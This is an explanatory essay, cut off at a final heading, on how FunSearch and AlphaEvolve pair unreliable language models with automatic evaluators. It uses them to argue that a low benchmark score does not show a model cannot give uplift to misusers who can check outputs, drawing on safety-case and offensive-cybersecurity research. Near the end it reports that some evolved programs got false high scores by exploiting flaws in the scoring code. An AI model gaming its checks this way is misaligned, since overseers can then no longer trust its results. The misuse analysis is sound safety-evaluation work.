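# What FunSearch and AlphaEvolve show about misuse of unreliable AI models by people who can test the outputs

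## Why would systems that discover mathematics matter for judging misuse?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are Google systems that look for new mathematics and better algorithms. In each, a language model writes programs and an automatic procedure scores them. Most of the programs fail or improve on nothing, but the systems keep the few that score well, and some of those have produced results new to mathematics. This bears on a common reassurance about AI safety, that a model which usually gets a task wrong cannot do much for someone who wants to cause harm with it.

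Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly once in a hundred tries. It is of little use to someone who cannot check the answers, because ninety-nine of every hundred are wrong and the right one looks like the rest. But the same model is useful to someone who can check each answer in a second, because finding a right one takes a hundred tries on average, which means less than two minutes of checking.

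The *generator* is the language model that proposes answers, usually as programs. A *candidate* is a proposed answer that hasn't been checked, and an *evaluator* is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores candidates (some authors write "verifier" or "oracle" instead). In FunSearch, a language model supplies ideas as code, and an automated evaluator guards against incorrect ones (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, *FunSearch*, 2023). AlphaEvolve has the same two parts, and it feeds some of the better-scoring programs back to the generator, which tries to improve on them (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

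A person who cannot check the answers can still ask many times and take the most common one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeatedly asking a model the same question, explains why this does not work when correct answers are rare. A majority vote picks the most frequent answer, so a few right answers among many wrong ones do not change the result. More tries therefore raise the chance that at least one answer is right, but do little to raise the chance that anyone picks it out. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this shortfall the generation-verification gap.

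### Checking and finding

An answer can be much easier to check than to find, as in Sudoku. The solver has to fill a grid of 81 cells so that every row, column and three-by-three box holds each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. This takes many tries because the constraints interact, and a wrong digit may not show up until thirty cells later. The checker only has to look for repeats in 27 groups of nine digits and confirm that the printed clues are still in place. This takes no skill at Sudoku and no copy of the solution, so a person can be a good judge of answers they could never have produced.

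In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses the puzzle as an example of asymmetry of verification, which means that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Other tasks lack this asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, takes about as much work as adding them. For some tasks, checking an answer takes longer than proposing one. Someone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for a population would take years.

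The asymmetry between finding an answer and checking it isn't fixed, because preparation can make checking easier. Anyone can mark a competition problem with an answer key, and a good set of test cases lets people see whether a program works without tracing it line by line. Somebody must prepare the key or the tests, but only once, and every later candidate is then easy to check. A typical product of such preparation is a *test harness*, an evaluator that runs a program under set conditions and records whether it does what is wanted. An assessment of misuse should therefore consider whether a patient person could build an easy check, as well as whether one already exists.

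Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are, and does more than pass or fail them.

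The Sudoku check described above does not provide a continuous reward, which measures how close an attempt is to correct. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, part of the AlphaEvolve documentation, advises users to return the share of tests that a program passes, so that a program that passes four tests out of five scores as closer to correct than one that passes none. A system with this kind of score can improve on partly correct attempts, while a system with only a pass or fail has to keep guessing. Guessing was still enough for the person in the opening example, who had a success rate of one in a hundred and could check only whether each try had worked.

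Jason Wei's claim about the five properties is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it. He predicts that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved within a few years. Although his claim is about training, similar reasoning applies to a search that someone runs with a finished model, because both involve proposing answers, scoring them and favouring those that scored well. Wei makes this connection when he describes AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check. He also notes that such a system may "overfit" to a single problem without any loss, because the user cares only about solving that one problem. His essay does not discuss misuse, but the same point applies to a person who needs one working answer and so does not need a model that is good at the task in general.

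There is some evidence that checking is also easier than finding on harder material than puzzles. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compares how many tool calls, such as web searches, models needed to find an obscure fact and to confirm a proposed answer. Confirming took fewer calls on most tasks, and the gap was larger on harder ones. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judged their own steps, with human annotators as the standard. All three were better at judging steps than at getting them right, with only a few problems showing the reverse. In both studies, however, the checker was a language model, which can make mistakes. The results are encouraging for people who have only a fallible evaluator, but they do not cover exact checks like the one a Sudoku allows.

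Some tasks have no evaluator even in principle. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) calls a task fully verifiable if the question alone determines the answer, as in arithmetic, formal proof and code with a complete specification. Medical diagnosis is only "ideally" verifiable, because further tests might settle what the question leaves open. Creative writing is unverifiable, because what counts as correct depends on taste. These categories describe whether there is a fact to check, not how much work checking takes, and a question with one correct answer may still need years of experiments.

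### What counts as help

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means open to them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to harm and proposes the ratio U = HAI / H, where HAI is what people achieve with the AI and H is what they achieve without it, using tools such as search engines and documentation. A ratio of 1 means that the model adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well with it. If people alone would score zero, the ratio goes to infinity, and the paper treats that as a warning that the model has given someone an ability they did not have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also calls for measuring the risk that a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has.

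*Filtered uplift* is uplift that a person gains by checking many unreliable outputs and using only those that pass. It is hard to estimate from the model's own score. The AI alone may do badly while people with the AI do well, because the people supply a check that the AI lacked. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that experimenters test people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI.

But the evaluator also raises H. Someone who can check a Sudoku automatically can also give the search to an ordinary solving program, which will finish before a language model has written its first grid. The language model therefore provides no uplift, even though the asymmetry is very large. A generator provides filtered uplift only if it produces right answers more often, or with fewer resources, than the next best source of guesses.

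### The argument in premises

An *inability argument* holds that a model is safe to release because it lacks the capability to cause or enable a given harm. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give its form as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". They consider it the simplest and best-understood argument that a system will not do a particular thing, and observe that developers were largely relying on it, openly or not, for the models of that time. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch an example of such an argument and suggest that for much more capable systems, developers could instead argue from safeguards or from how the system can be expected to behave.

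The readiest evidence for inability is a low score on a test. The following argument is directed at the step from the low score to the inability:

1. The model is sometimes right.
2. The user has an evaluator that separates right candidates from wrong ones.
3. Checking is cheap, and failed tries do the user little harm.
4. Therefore the model's failure rate alone does not bound what the user can get from it.

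The fact that a model usually fails is not enough on its own to show that it cannot help with misuse. This does not mean the model is dangerous, and the failure rate may still set a good bound on how much it can help when combined with the cost of each attempt, the quality of the evaluator and the user's budget.

Premise 1 is a weaker assumption than it may seem, which makes it hard to rule out. An evaluator can't find a right candidate if the model never produces one, but a short test can't distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that rarely does. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, a test of twenty tries will give it a score of zero about 82% of the time.

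Two sources make the argument about misuse directly, and both concern computer security. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Boyi Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers often have strong verifiers, because it is usually clear whether an attempt has worked, and that most audits of leading models ignore what attackers could do with such a signal and some money. They tested this with an open model and eight hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Success on a set of security puzzles from a high-school competition rose by more than 40% relative to the starting point, with no outside help. Their methods included retraining the model and revising its instructions as well as repeated tries, so the figure does not measure the effect of filtering alone.

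The security researcher Sean Heelan reaches a similar view from his own experiments in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He expects that some attack work will soon be limited by how much model output a group can pay for rather than how many specialists it employs. For this to happen, the model must be able to search the space of solutions unaided, with enough basic competence that extra spending lets it try new approaches. It must also have a verifier that is accurate, fast and needs no human labour. The first condition is stronger than premise 1, since a larger budget doesn't help a model that keeps repeating the same wrong idea.

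Both sources also limit premise 3. Wei and colleagues distinguish settings that an attacker can reset and try again from settings where earlier attempts have lasting effects, such as a service that locks an account after several failures. They allow the attacker only one attempt in the second kind. Heelan makes a similar exception for tasks in which a wrong move ends the search, and acknowledges that his experiments provide less information about them. The argument is therefore strongest where a person can make every attempt in private and use only the finished result outside.

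### What a proof of concept can establish

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve matter here as proofs of concept. They got dependable results out of undependable models, which refutes the general rule that nobody can. They don't show that the same arrangement would work for a given harm, because the premises have to hold again in each new field and mathematics is unusually favorable. A computer can run and score many candidate programs at a time, and a failed candidate uses some computing time and alerts nobody. However many discoveries these systems make in mathematics, the model's success rate on some harmful task may really be zero, or the only way to evaluate its outputs may be a slow and expensive experiment.

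Google evidently thinks that people might try to misuse AlphaEvolve. Google Cloud's *Prohibited use cases and restrictions* lists malicious purposes for which the system automatically refuses to process or generate code, including getting around cryptographic controls. The list doesn't show whether such an attempt would have succeeded.

The same limit applies to the other side of the dispute. Goemans and colleagues also call their own worked-out inability argument a proof of concept, meaning that such a case could be viable in principle but they remain significantly uncertain about the specifics. A developer who wants to use the argument for a particular model and a critic who wants to reject it both need figures for that model and the harm in question, starting with how often the model is right and what it takes for the user to find out.

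## How did FunSearch get new mathematics from mostly useless programs?

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports how often FunSearch's searches worked and roughly what they cost. The researchers used Codey, a code-writing model that Google built on its PaLM 2, and did not train it on the problems they gave it. They chose a fast model over a better but slower one because they planned to draw on the order of a million programs from it. Their main target was the cap set problem, an open question in combinatorics that is simple to state.

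### The cap set problem

Each point in a three-by-three grid has two coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. Rows and columns qualify, and so do lines that leave the grid at one edge and come back at the opposite one, such as (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0). The grid has 12 lines. A cap set is a set of points that contains no complete line, and the problem is to find the largest one.

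In two dimensions the largest such set has four points, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). These points use only the values 0 and 1, so no three of them can be all different in either coordinate, and three distinct points cannot be all the same in both. Five points are impossible. Each row can hold at most two, so five would have to be split two, two and one across the three rows. Besides its own row, three lines run through the lone point P, and together they cover the six points of the other two rows. Four of those six are in the set, so one of the three lines must contain two of them, and P completes that line.

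Each added dimension triples the number of points. In four dimensions, the points correspond to the 81 cards of the game SET, and the largest cap set has 20 points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. Eight dimensions give 6,561 points and about seven million lines. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that the search space there has around 3^1,600 possibilities, too many to try them all.

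A proposed set is still easy to check. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program can take each pair, work out the missing point and look for it in the set. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, which an ordinary computer can check almost instantly. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, stress that results of this type have low logical complexity because they are existence claims, which one finite example can prove. The evaluator is therefore exact, but a valid set of 512 points proves only that a cap set of that size exists, and leaves open whether there is one with 513.

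### The part that the model rewrites

The obvious way to use a language model here is to ask it for a large cap set. According to Omar Fawzi, one of FunSearch's authors, in slides from 2026, this does not work. FunSearch asks for much less. People write most of the program, and the model rewrites a single function inside it. The fixed part is the *skeleton*. For cap sets it is a greedy procedure, which takes the most promising point at each step and never goes back on a choice:

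```
start with an empty set
while some point is still allowed:
    add the allowed point with the highest priority
    rule out every point that would now complete a line
```

The model's part is the priority function, which takes a point and returns a number. The search begins with the least informative function possible:

```
def priority(point, n):
    return 0.0
```

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* explains that the skeleton takes points in dictionary order when their priorities are equal. In two dimensions it picks (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2) because that would complete a line, and then adds (1,0) and (1,1). No other point can be added, and this is already a largest set, so the trivial function that gives every point the same priority is good enough. In eight dimensions the same rule collects the 2^8 = 256 points without a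 2, only a little over half the record at the time. The model is used to find a better order.

Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, rebuilt FunSearch as open software for working mathematicians. They explain that the skeleton rejects any point that would complete a line, so the result is a cap set whatever numbers the priority function returns. A poor function produces a small cap set, but still a valid one. They expect the method to be most useful in such "hard-soft" settings, where the model's contribution can be imprecise because a strict procedure surrounds it.

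Oddly, the function ranks all the points in advance, regardless of which ones are already in the set. Ellenberg and colleagues compare this to a chess engine that ranks every possible move before the game and then always plays the highest-ranked legal one. Such an engine would play very badly. The method still works for cap sets, and the original team got no improvement from making the ranking depend on the points already chosen.

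### The search loop

FunSearch keeps its programs in ten separate populations, called islands, and starts each with a copy of the trivial function. It then repeats these steps, with many copies running at once:

1. The system picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, with a preference for high scores and short code.
2. It writes a prompt that contains the lower-scoring function as version 0, the higher-scoring one as version 1, and the heading of an empty version 2.
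3. The model fills in version 2. It makes four separate attempts at each prompt.
4. An evaluator puts each new function into the skeleton and runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. For cap sets it allows 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory. The score is the number of points in the set that comes out.
5. The evaluator discards programs that crash, exceed the limits or return something invalid. The system stores the others on the island that supplied the prompt, even if they score worse than the two programs they came from.
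6. Every four hours, the system empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island.

The model needs little understanding of cap sets. It is given two versions of a function, the lower-scoring one first, and writes a plausible next version. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model "does not use much context about the problem" and is better seen as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain interesting ideas. Most improvements are small, but they add up as the loop repeats.

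The preference for high scores in step 1 is very strong. The system groups programs that have identical scores and picks group *i* with probability

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the group's score and T is a "temperature" that controls how strict the selection is. T starts at 0.1, falls towards zero while the island takes in 30,000 programs, and then jumps back. Even at 0.1, a group whose sets are one point larger has e^10 times the chance of selection, or about 22,000 times. Once an island has some good programs, the poor ones stay in storage and hardly ever appear in a prompt.

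This makes it easy for a population to get stuck, because small changes to its best program may all make it worse. The islands guard against that by splitting the search into ten smaller experiments, and the resets move computing time from stalled experiments to copies of those that are doing well.

A typical run used 15 copies of the model and about 150 evaluators. It used more evaluators because a single evaluation can take minutes for many problems of interest. The evaluators ran on ordinary processors, which are much cheaper than the chips the model needs.

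Romera-Paredes and colleagues say the method works best under three conditions: a fast evaluator, a score that measures degrees of improvement, and a program skeleton with a separable part for the model to rewrite. In 2023 they considered the search for formal proofs outside its scope, because they saw no clear way to give partial credit to an unfinished proof. The cap set problem meets all three conditions. It has the continuous reward on Wei's list, since a set of 480 points scores higher than one of 450 even though neither is a record.

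### What it found

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, up from the earlier record of 496 that Fawzi gives in the same slides. The output was a short program that the team could read. The program ranked points partly by whether entries in mirrored positions matched, and the team used this clue to work out an explicit description of the set. That description resembles Hill's 1973 construction of the 112-point cap set in six dimensions.

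A separate question is how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. If c_n is its size in *n* dimensions, the long-run growth factor per dimension is C, the least upper bound of c_n^(1/n). C is at least 2, because the 2^n points without a 2 form a cap set, and at most 3, because there are only 3^n points in total. The best known upper bound is about 2.756. The new eight-dimensional set doesn't improve the lower bound, because it gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.18, while Hill's smaller set already gives 2.20.

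To improve the lower bound on C, the team searched for *admissible sets*, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. Each vector in an admissible set has *n* entries, *w* of them nonzero, and no two vectors have the same set of nonzero positions. Any three vectors must also differ in a prescribed way in at least one position. An admissible set with a vector for every possible choice of nonzero positions is called full and written I(n,w). A full I(15,10) has 3,003 vectors.

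FunSearch first found a full I(12,7), which raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed a symmetry in the program that built it and restricted the next searches to sets with the same symmetry. These produced a full I(15,10), for a bound of 2.2194, and then a partial set of 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each, for a bound of 2.2202. The team called this the largest improvement in 20 years. The difference compounds with every dimension, so after a thousand dimensions, growth by a factor of 2.2202 per dimension gives a set about 2.7 times as large as growth by a factor of 2.2180.

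The team also applied FunSearch to a practical problem, online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must place each in a bin before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, chooses the bin with the least space left that can still take the item. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a replacement. On test lists of 10,000 items, the rules from ten runs used on average 0.44% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90% for best fit and 4.20% for first fit, which takes the first bin with room. The advantage was smaller on another standard benchmark with lists of 120 items, where FunSearch's rule used 5.30% more bins than the minimum and best fit used 5.81% more.

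Many of the new rules put an item in a nearly full bin only if it fits very tightly, and otherwise choose a bin with more room. Best fit, by contrast, can leave a gap of 18 or 19 units when the smallest item measures 20, so no item can fill it.

Unlike the evidence for the cap set, the evidence for these rules is an average score over sample lists. A good score shows that a rule does well on similar lists but proves nothing about others. The researchers therefore followed the usual practice of selecting rules on one collection of lists and testing them on another. The tests included lists twice as long as those in training, and on lists of 100,000 items the excess fell to 0.03%.

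### How often it worked, and what it cost

Success varied a great deal from one problem to another. The supplement gives the results of repeated runs:

| Search | Goal | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap set in eight dimensions | 512 points | 4 of 140 |
| Admissible set I(12,7) | full set | 3 of 5 |
| Admissible set I(15,10), with symmetry | full set | 2 of 5 |
| Online bin packing | fewer bins than best fit and first fit | 10 of 10 |

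The result that drew the most attention was thus the least reliable, with about one success in 35 runs. Each run contains a huge number of programs, so this rate doesn't directly measure how often Codey wrote a good one. Runs that missed their goal could also be valuable. All 15 runs on admissible sets, including five on the partial 24-entry set, improved on the earlier growth bound.

Finding the full I(15,10) took about two million programs. According to the supplement, an experiment of that size would cost an estimated $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud, for 15 graphics processors and five servers over two days. That is 0.04 to 0.07 cents per program, including the evaluation. This is the price of one run, whether or not it succeeds. The estimate also assumes the use of StarCoder, a freely available model. None of StarCoder's five runs completed the set, although they did beat the earlier growth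 bound. There is no matching estimate for the eight-dimensional search.

Ellenberg and colleagues used much smaller budgets, giving each of seven models eight attempts at the eight-dimensional problem at $0.50 to $20 per attempt. The best set had 448 points, and the averages for the different models ranged from 348 to 390. These results are well above the trivial function's 256 points but below the old record of 496. The models may even have had an advantage, since FunSearch's winning program was public by then and could have been in their training data.

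Longer runs did not close the gap. With one of the models, eight short runs costing $4 in total produced a set of 379 points, while a single $25 run reached only 370. Ellenberg and colleagues suspect that the model relies too heavily on its own earlier programs, which are repeatedly included in the prompt. They recommend many short searches over a few long ones. The comparison covers only one model, but it suggests that starting again works better than continuing a stalled search.

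### Three ways for a program to be wrong

Some programs fail because they contain an error or exceed the limits on time and memory. The published accounts don't include the share that fail this way. Ellenberg and colleagues report only that every model they tried occasionally returned invalid Python. The user loses at most 30 seconds on a cheap processor to each failure.

Other programs run but break the rules of the problem. This would be the most dangerous kind of error if nobody checked, because a set of 600 points with one unnoticed line in it looks like a major discovery. It can't happen in the cap set search, because the skeleton never adds a point that completes a line. But a program can still break a different rule by calling an earlier version of the function, which would be an easy way to get a good score without a new idea. The evaluator rejects any program that does this.

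The remaining programs run, obey the rules and improve nothing. Nobody has published their share either, but the scores limit how many programs can be improvements. In eight dimensions, a run starts at 256 points, and the best runs end at 512. Each new best score adds at least one point, so a run can have at most 256 of them. If the run produces a million programs, fewer than one in 3,900 can raise its best score, and the true share is probably much lower, since some improvements add many points at once.

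A program that sets no record can still be useful, because it can appear in a later prompt and contribute an idea to one that does. But Codey would almost always fail a conventional test that gave it one attempt to improve on the best program so far, even though it produced the 512-point set.

### Whether the records still stand

FunSearch dates from 2023 and used Codey, a weak model by the standards of late 2026. But FunSearch's eight-dimensional record still stood in November 2026, when *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) listed 512 as the best known size.

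The growth record has been broken several times since FunSearch. *X-evolve* (2025), another search built on a language model, matched FunSearch's 2.2202 and then reached 2.2203 with a larger admissible set. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) reports that Naslund raised the bound to 2.22175, and then proves a bound of 2.2292. The total gain since FunSearch is about four times FunSearch's own. Lu's gain comes from a new kind of construction that drops a restriction of the admissible-set method.

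FunSearch had equalled the nine-dimensional record of 1,082 points, and Holden raised it to 1,104, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in exploring constructions and writing code. The new set has three layers, of 512, 80 and 512 points, and each large layer is FunSearch's 512-point cap set after a linear change of coordinates. Holden built the new set by applying a short, general recipe to a seven-dimensional set from 1994, without starting from FunSearch's set. The same recipe turns Hill's 112 points into FunSearch's 512, so a mathematician could in principle have found the 512-point set by hand decades earlier.

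## What did AlphaEvolve and later systems add?

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. As in FunSearch, a language model proposes programs and an evaluator scores them, but the new system drops most of the restrictions that FunSearch placed on both. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two along these lines:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model may change | one function, 10 to 20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
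| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate one candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many specialised chips at once |
| Candidates per search | millions | thousands |
| What the prompt contains | earlier programs | earlier programs, their scores and background material |
| Scores per candidate | one | one or several |

### Changes to the loop

The user marks the parts of a program that the model may rewrite, and the rest is the skeleton. The starting version has to run, but it can be as crude as functions that return constants. In each round the system builds a prompt from the program to be improved and several earlier ones, with their scores. The user can add instructions, equations or whole research papers to the prompt.

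The model usually outputs a list of edits, each of which pairs a passage of the current program with its replacement, so one response can change several distant parts of a long file. In 2025 the system used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones.

A new candidate first runs on a small case, which exposes faulty programs, and then on test sets of rising difficulty. It moves on only if its results so far are promising. If the full test takes 100 minutes and a one-minute test removes nine candidates in ten, the average testing time per candidate falls from 100 minutes to 11. However, this process also discards programs that do badly on easy cases but would do well on hard ones.

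The evaluator can also return several scores, such as speed and accuracy. Novikov and colleagues found that using several scores often helps even if the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs which excel on different measures tend to have different structures, so the prompts contain more varied examples and the model proposes more varied programs.

A better generator, by cutting the number of candidates from millions to thousands, makes slower evaluators practical. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. At that rate, a million candidates would need 100 million hours, while five thousand would need 500,000, which 5,000 processors could finish in a little over four days. This benefit applies equally to a misuser whose only check is a long simulation. It doesn't extend to tasks that need manual experiments, which Novikov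 and colleagues place outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

### Programs that search

FunSearch's cap set programs built one object directly. AlphaEvolve more often evolves programs that search for an object, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls "search mode". In this mode, the language model writes a conventional search that makes small random changes. Calling the model costs far more than scoring one graph or one list of numbers, so the search can test many more objects for the same money.

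The evaluator gives each program the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. The program's score is the quality of the best object it finds in that time. A single slow model call can thus start a search through millions of objects. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to score highest early on, while those that make fine adjustments score highest later. The final object often comes from a chain of different programs, each starting from the previous one's result.

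AlphaEvolve needs fewer candidates than FunSearch in the table partly because each candidate is a program that tries many guesses on ordinary processors, without using the language model. AlphaEvolve may therefore test at least as many objects as FunSearch, even though it generates fewer programs.

Search mode produces a record-setting object but doesn't necessarily explain it. When mathematicians want a general formula, they use a "generalizer mode", which scores each program on problems of many sizes. In one test, AlphaEvolve had to find how far a stack of *n* blocks can extend over the edge of a table. The answer, in block widths, is half the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. AlphaEvolve found the right form in one or two rounds, although the prompt disguised much of the context.

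### Four-by-four matrices in 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result of 2025 is a procedure for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, which works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, because the product has 16 entries and each is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that 2 by 2 matrices need seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

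Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, an entry in a collection of open problems, counts each multiplication of a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. It does not count additions or multiplications by fixed constants. This makes sense when the entries are themselves large matrices, because multiplying two of those takes much more computation than adding them. A matrix with 1,024 rows can be split into a 4 by 4 arrangement of blocks five times in succession. The calculation then takes 48^5 multiplications instead of 49^5, about 10% fewer.

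Under a looser rule, 48 is an old number. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a mathematical software forum, points out that a method Winograd published in 1968 already achieved it. Winograd's trick uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

Each of the 16 entries now takes two multiplications, for a total of 32. The 16 subtracted products each involve only one row or one column, so they can be reused for several entries. But the identity holds only if x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices, so the method fails when the entries are blocks. AlphaEvolve's result is the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's count among methods that also work on blocks.

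AlphaEvolve reached the result by evolving a search program. A procedure with 48 multiplications is equivalent to writing a certain table of 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 numbers as a sum of 48 simple terms. The first program searched for such sums with a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each new version from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of terms it reached and how often it got there. It also rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers so that a merely approximate procedure could not pass. The changes in one successful program built up over 15 rounds of edits and included random noise and a penalty for coefficients far from whole or half numbers.

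The same approach improved the records for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. For two 3 by 3 matrices, it only matched the existing record of 23 multiplications.

Others soon refined the 48-step procedure. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas and Pernet (2025) used a symmetry of the problem to convert the procedure to rational coefficients, so it no longer needs complex numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) added a version with smaller numerical errors. The count has not changed, and the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* still listed 48 as the best known in November 2026. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a 47-step procedure, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

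Epoch AI lists a 47-term procedure for ordinary numbers as unsolved and considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) proves that any shorter procedure must replace at least 13 of the 48 terms in one of the rational versions, so small changes to that version will not reach 47.

### Fifty problems and a scheduler

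Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems from several branches of mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. These are percentages of problems, so they don't measure how often a program AlphaEvolve generated was an improvement. Many of the matched constructions were probably already the best possible.

Most of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. It also lowered the upper bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

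The most useful early result relied on a *simulator*, an evaluator that runs a model of the world to predict how a candidate would behave. Google's data centres must assign each incoming job to a machine with enough processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still partly free, that processor capacity is wasted. Assigning the jobs is a two-dimensional version of the bin packing problem that FunSearch worked on. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the available machines, and a simulator scored each version on records of past workloads.

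The winning function fits in a few lines. It beat the existing one on recent workloads not used in the search, and Google then deployed it everywhere. It recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, and measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results. A poor function would have wasted capacity but could not have sent a job to an unsuitable machine, because the function ranked only machines the scheduler had already approved.

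Another project combined automated tests with slower review by human experts. AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for attention, a central calculation in language models, and made one part of it 32% faster. During the search, the automated tests compared each new version with the original on random inputs. Such tests can miss rare errors, so experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. They had to examine only one program, however many the search had produced. A check that takes experts a long time is much less of an obstacle when automated tests have already removed nearly all the candidates.

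### Sixty-seven problems, including the failures

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, says more about failure. It covers all 67 problems the four mathematicians tried, even those they attempted only briefly. Some had known solutions, so readers can see how far the system fell short. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

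AlphaEvolve could do well on one problem and badly on a similar one. Two problems start with a set of whole numbers and compare the set of all sums of two members with the set of all differences. The first asks how large the set of sums can be relative to the set of differences, measured by an exponent. Without any hints, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on this exponent from 1.0598 to 1.1219. The second asks how large the set of differences can be relative to the set of sums. AlphaEvolve reached only about 1.21 on this problem, although a known construction gives 1.2715.

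In another case, the four believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true, and they used AlphaEvolve to confirm this. The search suggested that more pairs would work. They then realised that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions. This led them to conjecture two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

People using other tools soon beat several of AlphaEvolve's records. On a problem about how flat a certain kind of function can be, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with conventional optimization. The team then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it found similar methods that reached 0.961. Such comparisons matter for uplift. On this problem, AlphaEvolve gave no advantage over a good conventional method in its first result, but it did in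 the longer run.

The clearest failures are those where a better answer was already known:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total of every *d*-th term stays between −2 and 2, for every *d* | 380 | 1,160 |
| Lower bound for the constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality | 1.533 | 1.5675 |
| Upper bound for the constant in an uncertainty principle from Fourier analysis | 0.3216 | 0.3102 |

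The first two figures benefited from hints, and without one the sequence had only 200 terms.

AlphaEvolve also searched for counterexamples to several famous conjectures and found none. This is only weak evidence that the conjectures are true, since a search that is too weak to find existing counterexamples would also find none. The table gives three cases in which AlphaEvolve missed a better object.

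Georgiev and his co-authors conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because of the time and effort required. It works well when the score rises smoothly as a candidate improves, but they doubt it suits problems that need a deep new idea. Like FunSearch, it cannot show that no better object exists. Some programs also got false high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring code.

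### From research project to cloud service

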